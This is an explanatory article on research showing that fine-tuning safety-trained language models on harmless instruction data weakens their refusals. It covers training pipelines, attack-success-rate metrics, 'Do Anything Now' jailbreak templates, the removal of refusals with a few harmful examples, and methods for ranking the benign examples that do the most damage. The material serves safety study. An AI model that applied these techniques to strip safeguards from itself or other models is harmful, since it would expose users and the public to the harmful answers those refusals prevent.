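# How later helpfulness training weakens a language model's refusals

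## What is refusal behavior, and what training comes after it?

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines a request. For example, a commercial chatbot asked for help building a bomb will usually reply briefly that it cannot help. Developers train models to refuse such requests, then often train them further for purposes unrelated to safety, such as solving harder mathematics problems or following instructions more exactly. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first reported, in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that this later training can make a model refuse less even when the training data contain nothing harmful.

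### How a model learns to refuse

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. The result, called a base model, may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, and it does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into an assistant.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with replies. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make similar replies more probable. To teach the model to refuse, developers include harmful requests paired with refusals.

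*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the most fully documented recipes of this kind, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published with its data, code and intermediate models. About 111,000 of its roughly 939,000 SFT prompts came from datasets on safety and non-compliance. Some of those prompts are harmless requests that call for a helpful answer, because a model learns to refuse too much if alarming words appear in its training data only alongside refusals. When the team left out the safety datasets, the 8-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

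The score of 74.7 without any dedicated safety data is probably this high partly because ordinary assistant data also contain refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, took its general examples from a public instruction dataset after removing every reply that opened with a refusal.

SFT trains a model on answers to imitate, and preference optimization adds examples of what to avoid by training the model to favor the better of two answers to the same prompt. Open training recipes commonly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed answer pairs without a reward model (a separate network that scores answers). For each pair, DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring the change against a frozen copy of the starting model.

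In a safety pair, the chosen answer is a refusal. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, both answers in the pair come from the model being trained. It answers each harmful prompt three times, and if at least one answer is a refusal and at least one is unsafe, the refusal becomes the chosen answer and the unsafe one becomes the rejected answer. The pairs therefore come only from prompts that the model refuses inconsistently.

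The method itself, however, does not favor refusing. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues collected four answers to each prompt and had another model, GPT-4o, rate them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They treated the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one. Harmlessness was not one of the four criteria, although some of the prompts came from the safety datasets.

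Reinforcement learning doesn't use example answers. The model writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can reward safety at this stage too. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a short SFT phase first teaches a model to reason about safety in a structured way. Reinforcement learning then rewards safe content in both the final answer and the reasoning trace, the long chain of thought written before it. *JT-SAFE-V2* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which structured rewards strengthen safety compliance after SFT.

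Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the variant that matters most for what follows, trains a model on its own attempts and rewards only those that a program confirms are correct. For school mathematics problems in Tülu 3, the program extracts the final number from an attempt and compares it with the known solution. A match earns 10 points and anything else earns nothing. The objective also includes a KL penalty, a term that discourages the model from moving too far from a reference model. Of the just under 30,000 prompts, half are mathematics problems and half are instructions with a constraint that software can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. A model that declined a mathematics problem would earn nothing, and the stage has no prompts meant to reward it for declining a harmful request.

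### The usual order of stages

Put together, the Tülu 3 recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model looks like this:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Amount | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example answers | 939,344 prompts | About 111,000 prompts from safety and non-compliance datasets |
| DPO | A better and a worse answer to one prompt | 271,409 pairs | Some safety prompts, but no rating for harmlessness |
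| RLVR | Its own attempts, checked by a program | 29,946 prompts | No safety datasets |

Most of the dedicated safety training comes at the start, with less of it in later stages. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) kept the same order of SFT, DPO and RLVR for a newer family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and released every intermediate checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the first two stages, reports that they contain 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Of these, 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply comply with.

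The stages come in this order for practical reasons. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward until the model can produce a valid attempt, and SFT gets it that far with few resources. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends putting preference training second, to settle matters of taste and safety before the model is rewarded mainly for finishing tasks. Otherwise, it warns, reinforcement learning will remove a guardrail if that raises the completion rate by a few points. This advice comes from engineering practice and assumes that a guardrail put in place at the second stage will last through the third.

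Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that assumption in *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon. Their pipeline has eight stages: SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding and instruction-following, then three rounds of training on tasks that use tools, and finally a round to improve open-ended answers. They say the order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. They were writing about capabilities, but those parameters also determine whether a model refuses. To address the problem, they compare each stage with the checkpoint it started from, but the benchmarks they use for this do not include a refusal test. Their SFT mixture of nine million examples also has no safety category, so any refusals the finished model gives most likely come from the general chat data or from pretraining.

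Safety training can also come before post-training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) moved it into the last part of base-model training and found that the models still gave few harmful answers after an SFT stage with no safety prompts.

Safety training can happen at many points in a model's training, so comparisons need a fixed starting point. This is usually the safety-trained checkpoint, which is the model saved after safety training and before the later stage being studied. In Tülu 3, this checkpoint is the model at the end of SFT, and the later stages are DPO and RLVR.

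### Where training for helpfulness alone can follow

The first place this later training can happen is the developer's own pipeline, as the table above shows. This is the hardest place to study from outside, since most companies release only the finished model. Fully open projects such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are valuable mainly because anyone can test the model before and after each stage.

Later training can also happen through a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads a dataset, the company trains its own model on it, and the customer gets to use the result without seeing the weights. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, the only training setting they could control was the number of passes over the data. They describe a possible accident in which a customer turns a safety-trained model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training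 to carry over, and does not check. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and it will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can train it further or merge it with another model, and the result is called a derivative model. To judge whether a derivative has lost refusals, we need to know which version it started from. Meta published Llama 3.1 70B both as a base model and as an "Instruct" model that had already gone through post-training. Lambert and colleagues compared their own 70-billion-parameter model with two derivatives from other groups. A Nemotron model started from Instruct and so inherited Meta's safety training,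 while Hermes 3 started from the base model. If Hermes 3 refuses less than Llama 3.1 Instruct, the difference is not a loss, because Hermes 3 never had Meta's safety training.

Further training by outsiders can also strengthen refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* started from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo 3 and added its own safety examples and safety pairs.

These settings all involve benign fine-tuning, which is further training on data that contains no harmful requests or answers and is not intended to remove refusals. Two related phenomena are easy to confuse with its effects. One is the deliberate removal of refusals with harmful data. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. The other is "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area begins to misbehave in unrelated ones. Wang,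 Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, attribute this finding to 2025 work by Betley and colleagues.

### Scoring refusals

To measure how often a model refuses, researchers send it a fixed list of harmful prompts and count the refusals. The version of HarmBench that Lambert and colleagues used has 321 blunt requests on topics such as cybercrime, chemical weapons and harassment. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 prompts, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit.

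Other lists contain jailbreaks, prompts that surround a harmful request with text designed to get around the refusal. This text may set up a role-play or claim that the usual rules no longer apply. One of the Tülu 3 tests puts HarmBench requests inside "Do Anything Now" templates, which tell the model to play a character without restrictions. A model can keep refusing plain requests while complying with disguised ones, so tests that use them measure different things.

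Researchers then have to decide whether each reply counts as a refusal. The simplest method is to search for stock phrases such as "I can't". Wang and colleagues do this, and count any reply without such a phrase as a success for the person asking. Another method is to use a judge model to classify replies by their meaning. Lambert and colleagues use WildGuard, a classifier trained for this purpose, and *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checks whether WildGuard and a phrase search agree on the same replies. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy, the request, the reply and a scoring guide, and had it score the reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their main figure is the share of replies that score 5. This is stricter than counting non-refusals, because a vague or useless reply is not a refusal but would not score 5 either. The reliability of these judgments is a separate question,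 and figures from different judges are not interchangeable.

The most common summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that the model answers instead of refusing, as decided by a judge. The word "attack" comes from research on jailbreaks, but the term also covers plain requests. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts before a training stage and 80 of the same 100 after it, its ASR rises from 5% to 20%. This change can accurately be described as a 15-point drop in the refusal rate or a quadrupling of harmful answers, so it helps to have the rates from before and after training.

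A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0% ASR, so test suites also check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that only look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. XSTest, the best-known set, has 250 safe prompts of this sort and 200 unsafe ones. Lambert and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for the whole set, on which a model that refused every prompt would score 44% and a model that answered every prompt would score 56%. Some published "safety scores" therefore combine refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, and a drop in such a score does not necessarily mean that the model answered more harmful requests.

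Commercial developers also report the two sides together. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a high rate of harmless responses to single harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A product may also block a request that its model would have answered. For instance, Anthropic runs separate classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 and accepts that they will block some legitimate cybersecurity work. Further training of the model doesn't change these filters, so it can weaken only the model's own refusals.

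The over-refusal figure also helps in interpreting a change in ASR. Suppose the model whose ASR rose from 5% to 20% refused 12 of 100 harmless look-alikes before the stage. If it refuses only 2 of them afterwards, it has become more willing to answer anything that sounds alarming, and its users would welcome part of that change. If it still refuses 12, the stage has weakened its refusals of harmful requests without reducing over-refusal.

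## Does fine-tuning on harmless instructions weaken refusals?

Fine-tuning on harmless instructions usually weakens refusals, but the measured drop ranges from one or two percentage points to most of a model's refusals. Much of that variation comes from how aggressively researchers train the model, and the rest comes from the starting model, the data and how they count refusals.

### The 2023 experiment

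Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Before this training, both models refused nearly all plainly harmful requests. The researchers used ordinary public collections of instructions and answers. They trained both models on Alpaca, which has about 50,000 examples from Stanford, and Dolly, which has about 15,000 examples from the company Databricks. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to follow instructions about images.

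They trained on each dataset for one pass. For Llama, they updated all of the model's weights and took the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and batch size (the number of examples behind each update) from Meta's official recipe. At 128 examples per batch, one pass takes roughly 390 updates for Alpaca and about 115 for Dolly.

The table shows the share of Qi and colleagues' 330 test prompts for which GPT-4 scored the reply 5, the maximum for harmfulness. They used the same system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) before and after training, so the prompt cannot explain the change.

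| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

All five got worse, though none came near the 88.8% that GPT-3.5 Turbo reached after ten openly harmful examples. In both models and with every dataset, refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety training covered these topics less well, or that the pretraining data had a similar bias.

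They then repeated the Alpaca training with a higher learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁵) and smaller batches of 16 to 64 examples. Harmfulness generally rose further, possibly because larger and less stable updates move the weights farther from the safety-trained checkpoint. Extra passes over the data did not reliably increase harmfulness.

### Results on newer models

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report some of the largest losses on newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples for five passes, then tested them on Qi and colleagues' prompts. GPT-4o mini judged the replies.

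They also compared full training, which updates every weight, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method that needs fewer computing resources. LoRA freezes the original weights. For some of the weight matrices, it trains a pair of small matrices and adds their product to the frozen weights. The table shows the ASR in each case, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Before | 100 examples, full | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, full | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
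|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |

Full training on 100 examples took only 25 updates. At that size, Dolly weakened refusals by a similar amount, raising the attack success rate (ASR) to 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen. More safety training beforehand did not prevent this. Guo and colleagues trained versions of both models on roughly 10,000 additional harmful prompts paired with refusals, which lowered the ASR to 0%. After full training on 100 Alpaca examples, it rose to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen.

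Some of these runs damaged general abilities as well as refusals. Llama's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A developer who checked the 5,000-example model would not release it. Qwen is more worrying because it lost most of its refusals after 100 examples while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

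Fine-tuning on narrow tasks can also weaken refusals substantially. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of three datasets, then tested it on three sets of harmful prompts. The attack success rate (ASR) was 34% to 39% after training on GSM8K, which contains grade-school arithmetic problems, and 33% to 38% after MedQA, which contains medical questions. After general instructions from OpenOrca, it was similar, at 34.5% to 39.5%. The same model had an ASR of 7% at the start of another training run in the paper. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, reached 39% to 46% after GSM8K.

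These figures deserve some caution because Asif and Mohammadi Amiri don't give the learning rate, batch size or number of updates when they describe their set-up. They also report more exact matches than correct answers on GSM8K, although they define an exact match as the stricter measure.

Wang and colleagues got a very different result with a similar setup. They used LoRA to train three models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, for 300 updates of four examples each. They then tested the models on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and had a judge model score the replies from 1 to 5. After training, the average score for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had risen from 1.01 to 1.13, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 1.04 and Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged 1.00.

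A longer run of 1,000 updates left Llama-3.2-3B with an ASR of 4%. Training on narrow tasks did not lead to a higher ASR. It was 3% after training on 1,000 GSM8K problems and 2% after 1,000 examples of summarizing chat conversations. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri reported an ASR of 36% on AdvBench for a larger Llama model trained on GSM8K.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o mini on Alpaca and Dolly, with five passes over the data, or about 2,300 updates. On average, the fine-tuned models were less harmful than the original, whereas fine-tuning had made GPT-3.5 Turbo more harmful in 2023.

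The service logged a check of each new model against OpenAI's usage policies before the customer could use it. Fraser and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added safeguards somewhere in the process, so the result applies to the service as a whole and is little evidence about the training itself. When the fine-tuned models did answer hateful requests, they sometimes produced a kind of abusive text that the original model never produced.

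Fraser and colleagues found large increases in harmfulness when they trained two open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on Alpaca and Dolly with LoRA. Whether these models lost refusals is less clear, because they describe both as instruction-tuned but link to the base releases. Teaching a base model to answer questions could raise its harmfulness score without removing any refusals.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a higher ASR for Llama 2 and Mistral 7B after training on GSM8K, code or SST2, a sentiment-classification task. A similar doubt applies here, because the paper's link for Llama 2 also leads to the base release.

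### Why the results differ so much

Learning rate and batch size explain a good part of the disagreement. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and got an attack success rate (ASR) of 16.0%, measured by searching responses for refusal phrases. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and gradient accumulation, which combines several batches into one update. The best combination had an ASR of 4.6%.

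To test whether gentler training teaches the model less, Kim and colleagues gave the gentler runs more passes over the data and scored the resulting models on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following. The models did about as well as before, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that, at least on small models and ordinary instructions, a developer can avoid much of the loss of refusals without giving up the benefits of the training.

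*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) reports similar results, though it used examples selected for the damage they do. Harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5 × 10⁻⁵ and tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 20 for full training, so those results are better read as the effect of aggressive settings than as a typical outcome.

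LoRA delays the damage more than it prevents it. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, Llama kept its refusals after 100 examples but lost many of them after 5,000. Their longer LoRA run used 25,000 examples, counting repeats, while Wang and colleagues' 300 updates used only 1,200. Wang and colleagues also used half the learning rate and smaller adapter matrices. Given these differences, the two sets of LoRA results are compatible. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's higher figures would also be consistent with them if their runs were long.

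Even a short LoRA run can weaken refusals, however. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 0% to 11.0% for Guo and colleagues' Llama version with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 0% to 24.5% for a version with only 256. The standard Llama model, which started at 6.2%, ended lower than either. A very low ASR before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well refusals will last.

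The starting model matters too. After fine-tuning on the same 5,000 examples with the same LoRA settings, Qwen2.5 had an ASR of 9.1% and Llama 3.1 had 44.8%, although Llama's ASR was slightly lower before fine-tuning.

The format of the prompt also affects the measured harmfulness rate. Before Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, its rate was 5.5% with the system prompt for Alpaca and 1.8% with one that told it to always carry out users' instructions. If researchers train with one prompt or chat template (the markup that separates the user's turns from the model's) and test with another, they measure the combined effect of the training and the change in format.

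Many of these figures are hard to compare because the studies used different judges, but that difference probably does not explain the gap between 3% and 36% after GSM8K. Wang and colleagues' phrase search counts vague or useless replies as successes, which would normally raise the ASR. Their judge model gave the same replies an average score of 1.06 out of 5, which confirms that they contained very little harmful content.

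Chance also affects the scores. Fraser and colleagues repeated each of their open-model runs five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. When a model sampled its replies at random, sending it the same prompts again also changed its score. A difference of three or four points, such as Llama's apparent improvement from 6.2% to 2.4% averaged over only two runs, may therefore be due to chance.

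Some harmless datasets weaken refusals much more than others. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 and 50,000 examples from Orca, another set of general instructions, and found attack success rates of 0.0% and 0.2%. A model trained on Alpaca had a rate of 18.5%, though the Orca models scored about as well on MT-Bench. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. Harmfulness rose much less than with the original answers, which suggests that most of the effect comes from whatever in those answers is new to the model.

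Wang and colleagues suggest that some supposedly harmless datasets may not be entirely harmless. They checked several with Llama Guard, a content-moderation model. It flagged 0.6% of the cleaned Alpaca data and 5.0% of a dataset in which the model takes on an "absolutely obedient" identity.

These flags explain little of the damage. The obedience dataset comes from one of Qi and colleagues' deliberate attacks, so it is not ordinary data. Llama-3.1-8B also had a harmfulness score of only 1.00 after training on it, compared with 1.13 after cleaned Alpaca. A selection of 100 Alpaca examples that resemble harmful data had no flags but raised the score to 1.59.

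### What to expect from an ordinary run

Fine-tuning a standard chat model of 3 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA, on about 1,000 ordinary examples or fewer and for a few hundred updates, should result in an ASR of roughly 0% to 5% on plain harmful requests, which is close to where these models start. With several thousand examples and repeated passes, the ASR rises to about 9% to 45%, depending on the model. Narrow tasks such as arithmetic or medical questions do not appear to be safer than general instructions.

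The best evidence on full training at recommended settings still comes from Llama 2, whose harmfulness rate rose from almost zero to between 12% and 19%. Carefully chosen training settings can bring the attack success rate down to about 5%, while a high learning rate with small batches can push it to between 58% and 75% on newer models. None of the open-weight models in these experiments had more than 8 billion parameters, so these ranges may not hold for larger ones.

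## Which harmless examples do the most damage?

Harmless examples differ widely in how much they weaken refusals, even within one dataset. In one experiment, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 0% to 13%, while fine-tuning it on 100 selected ones raised the rate to 71%. Researchers have several explanations. The damaging examples may resemble harmful data, be unusual for the model, move its weights in a dangerous direction, or train it to answer prompts it would have refused.

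### Resemblance to harmful data

For *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) removed malicious prompts and stock refusals from Alpaca and Dolly. They ranked the remaining examples by closeness to ten harmful ones, each pairing a request about illegal activity with an answer that complies.

They measured closeness in two ways. The simpler way compares the model's representation at the end of a harmless answer with its representation at the end of a harmful one. Representations are the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text.

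The other way uses each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's weights. A training step with learning rate η on example z lowers the model's loss (its prediction error) on another example z′ by about η g(z) · g(z′), where g is the gradient. The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, so training on a harmless answer can make a harmful one more probable.

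He and colleagues gave each harmless example this score:

score(z) = g(z) · h − g(z) · s

Here h is the average gradient over the ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and s is the average over the same requests paired with safe answers. Both averages include only the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each answer, which usually show whether the model is refusing.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on the 100 top-ranked examples for 25 updates and then tested on AdvBench. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over five runs.

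| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Top 100 by representation | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Top 100 by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Whole dataset, one pass | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The top Alpaca examples did about as much damage as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave an attack success rate of 65.8%. Examples chosen with Llama 2 also damaged other models, though their advantage over random examples was smaller. The attack success rate for Llama-3-8B was 57.0% with the representation-based selection and 25.9% with random examples.

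Unexpectedly, the representation method's top picks from Alpaca were all lists, and the gradient method's picks included lists and mathematics questions. To test the effect of the format itself, the researchers rewrote the answers to 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, which raised the ASR from 13.0% to 55.5%. They suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a reply, so a model that has learned to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with "I'm sorry".

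Format is only part of the explanation, because examples with the same format also differ in how much damage they do. Training on 100 random arithmetic problems from GSM8K gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 41.0%. The 100 problems ranked highest by the gradient method gave 53.4% and the 100 ranked lowest gave 19.4%, with similar gains in arithmetic. The representation method ranked these problems backwards, with an ASR of 18.3% for its top 100 and 47.3% for its bottom 100.

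Resemblance to harmful data doesn't fully explain the damage either. When He and colleagues ranked Dolly only by similarity to harmful examples, the top 100 gave an ASR of 4.9% and the bottom 100 gave 47.9%. The ranking put the more damaging examples at the top only when they also subtracted similarity to safe answers. Since h and s come from the same requests, their difference mostly reflects the contrast between complying and refusing. The full score therefore probably measures how far an example pushes the model from refusing toward complying.

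### Outliers and overlap with safety data

In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues found damaging examples without comparing them to harmful data. They scored each example by g(z) · g(z), the squared size of its gradient. Examples with high scores are outliers that would change the model unusually strongly.

Over 90% of the first examples they selected had very short answers. Training on these examples weakened refusals, but the model's harmful replies were only about a word long. They therefore added a term that favors longer answers. Training on 100 Dolly examples selected with this term raised the average harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.18 to 3.71 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for random examples and 3.40 for examples selected by the gradient ranking from *What is in Your Safe Data?*.

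This result fits Fraser and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's own answers do less damage than answers from elsewhere, since they require less change to the model. However, the corrected score is higher for long answers as well as unusual ones, so the result is not a clean test of the outlier explanation.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether the damage also depends on the data used for the original safety training. Companies rarely publish those data, so the researchers built their own safety-trained checkpoints from Llama 2 base models. They trained some checkpoints on the safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data and others on the least similar. They then fine-tuned the checkpoints on Alpaca or on summaries of chat conversations.

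In all eight comparisons, the high-similarity checkpoint ended up more harmful, by 3 to 10 percentage points. The largest gap, 80.3% against 70.0% harmful replies, was for a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 safety examples and then on chat summaries. But the high-similarity checkpoints of that size were already more harmful before fine-tuning, at 16.7% on average against 10.3%. In three of the eight cases, randomly chosen safety examples gave a worse result than the most similar ones. Using all of the roughly 7,700 safety examples made a bigger difference, lowering the 13-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful replies to 53.3%.

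The similarity effect is therefore modest. It is compatible with the gradient ranking, in which the damaging examples are those least like safe answers, because Hsiung and colleagues compared representations rather than gradients. Two examples can have similar representations because they share a topic or format, but their gradients can still point in opposite directions if one answer complies and the other refuses.

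### Scoring examples by how they move the weights

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different team from Wang, Hu and colleagues in the previous section) studied how a model's weights change throughout training. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on preferences for safe answers, then used the resulting weight changes to define a danger direction and a safety direction.

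They then fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly. In all six runs, the weights moved steadily in the danger direction and little in the safety direction. Qwen3-8B's weights did much of this moving early, while its score from an automated safety rater fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, even though the weights were moving more slowly. This suggests that a model's weights can drift somewhat before its refusals weaken quickly.

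The result may be less specific to danger than the name "danger direction" suggests. The researchers found the danger direction with SFT and the safety direction with DPO. Fine-tuning on Alpaca is also SFT on direct answers, so some of the shared movement may come from the training method or from learning to answer in general.

Their risk score, called SQSD, applies the same idea to individual examples in three steps:

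1. Calculate how one training step on the example would change each of the weight matrices that LoRA trains.
2. Scale each change to the same size, measure how far it points in the danger direction, and subtract how far it points in the safety direction.
3. Add the results across all the matrices.

The score is Σ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ), where uₘ is the scaled change to matrix m, and dₘ and sₘ are the two directions for that matrix. Without the scaling, the ranking is biased toward short answers, as it was in the outlier study.

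To test the score, the researchers ranked each dataset and took five groups of 1,000 examples, from the riskiest to the safest. They trained a separate model on each group. A good ranking should give an ASR that falls from one group to the next. These are the results for Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly:

| Ranking method | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
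| Gradient similarity | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| Outlier score | 48.4% | 34.7% | 7.3% | 36.4% | 20.9% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Across three models, two datasets and two versions of the danger direction, the attack success rate (ASR) fell steadily in 10 of 12 tests. With the five competing methods, it fell steadily in only 2 of 30. The gradient-similarity ranking worked for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Dolly, where the ASR fell from 56.6% to 16.9%, but it failed in the other five settings. A method that finds 100 very damaging examples may therefore be little use for judging the rest of a dataset.

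The reward model in the table rates the safety of each example's content. The average gap between its riskiest and safest groups was 43.8 points, close to SQSD's 49.9. Some of the riskiest Alpaca and Dolly examples may therefore be at least mildly unsafe.

The rankings also transferred to larger models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used scores from Qwen3-8B to choose training data for the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions. After training on the riskiest group, the 32-billion-parameter model had an ASR of 28.9%, compared with 2.0% for the safest group. Harmless data can therefore weaken refusals in large models, although the riskiest group did more damage to the 14-billion-parameter model, where the ASR was 55.1%.

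Gradient methods can also rank the much larger datasets that developers use in post-training. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) scored every SFT example in Tülu 3 by its similarity to unsafe answers, removed the top 20%, and trained three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on the rest. They tested the models with a jailbreak that adds an optimized string to each harmful request. For Qwen3-1.7B, the attack success rate was 37% with the filtered data and 47.7% with the full dataset. When they instead removed the 20% that a judge model rated least safe, the rate was 47.3%, so unsafe content explains little of the effect in this dataset.

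The filter removed word problems that work through arithmetic in prose more often than problems with explicit algebra. It also tended to remove simple coding tasks and solutions containing Python execution errors. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may reinforce immediate compliance. They did not test this by removing one type at a time, and they describe the patterns as only suggestive.

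### Harmless prompts that the model refuses

Wang, Hu and colleagues propose a more specific cause. Suppose a model refuses a harmless prompt because it sounds dangerous, and is then trained to answer it helpfully. The model has to switch from refusing to complying, and if that change generalizes, it may also start to comply with harmful requests.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding safety-related keywords to ordinary Alpaca prompts and keeping the original harmless answers. They varied the number of keywords and either put them at the start or end of the prompt or scattered them through it. For each number, they used the same keywords in all three positions. Each cell in the table gives the share of these prompts that the model refused before training, followed by its ASR on AdvBench after 300 updates.

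| Position | One keyword | Two keywords | Four keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 → 0.13 | 0.81 → 0.09 | 1.00 → 0.17 |
| End | 0.72 → 0.09 | 0.64 → 0.06 | 0.94 → 0.05 |
| Scattered | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.43 → 0.32 | 0.91 → 0.69 |

The four-keyword column has the clearest comparison. The model initially refused 94% of prompts with the keywords at the end and 91% with the same keywords scattered. After training, the attack success rate was 5% with the keywords at the end and 69% with them scattered.

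Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that two conditions must hold together. First, the training must require a large change, meaning that the model initially refuses many of the prompts. One scattered keyword caused few refusals and led to an ASR of only 11%. Second, the model must have no shortcut, a superficial rule that lets it give the new answers without changing how it refuses in general. When the keywords were always at the end, the model could learn to ignore words in that position, but it had no such rule for scattered keywords.

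Each cell was run with only one random seed, so only large gaps, such as 5% to 69%, are strong evidence. The shortcut explanation is still an inference, because the researchers have no way to measure in advance whether a dataset offers a shortcut. Another possible, narrower explanation is that the model learned to ignore alarming words anywhere in a prompt.

A second experiment makes that reading less likely, because it reworded the prompts instead of inserting keywords. It used four versions of the same 100 harmless prompts, all with the same answers. The model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the prompts in each version, respectively. Training on these versions led to average harmfulness scores of 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 out of 5, compared with 1.00 for the original prompts. This experiment also used one seed.

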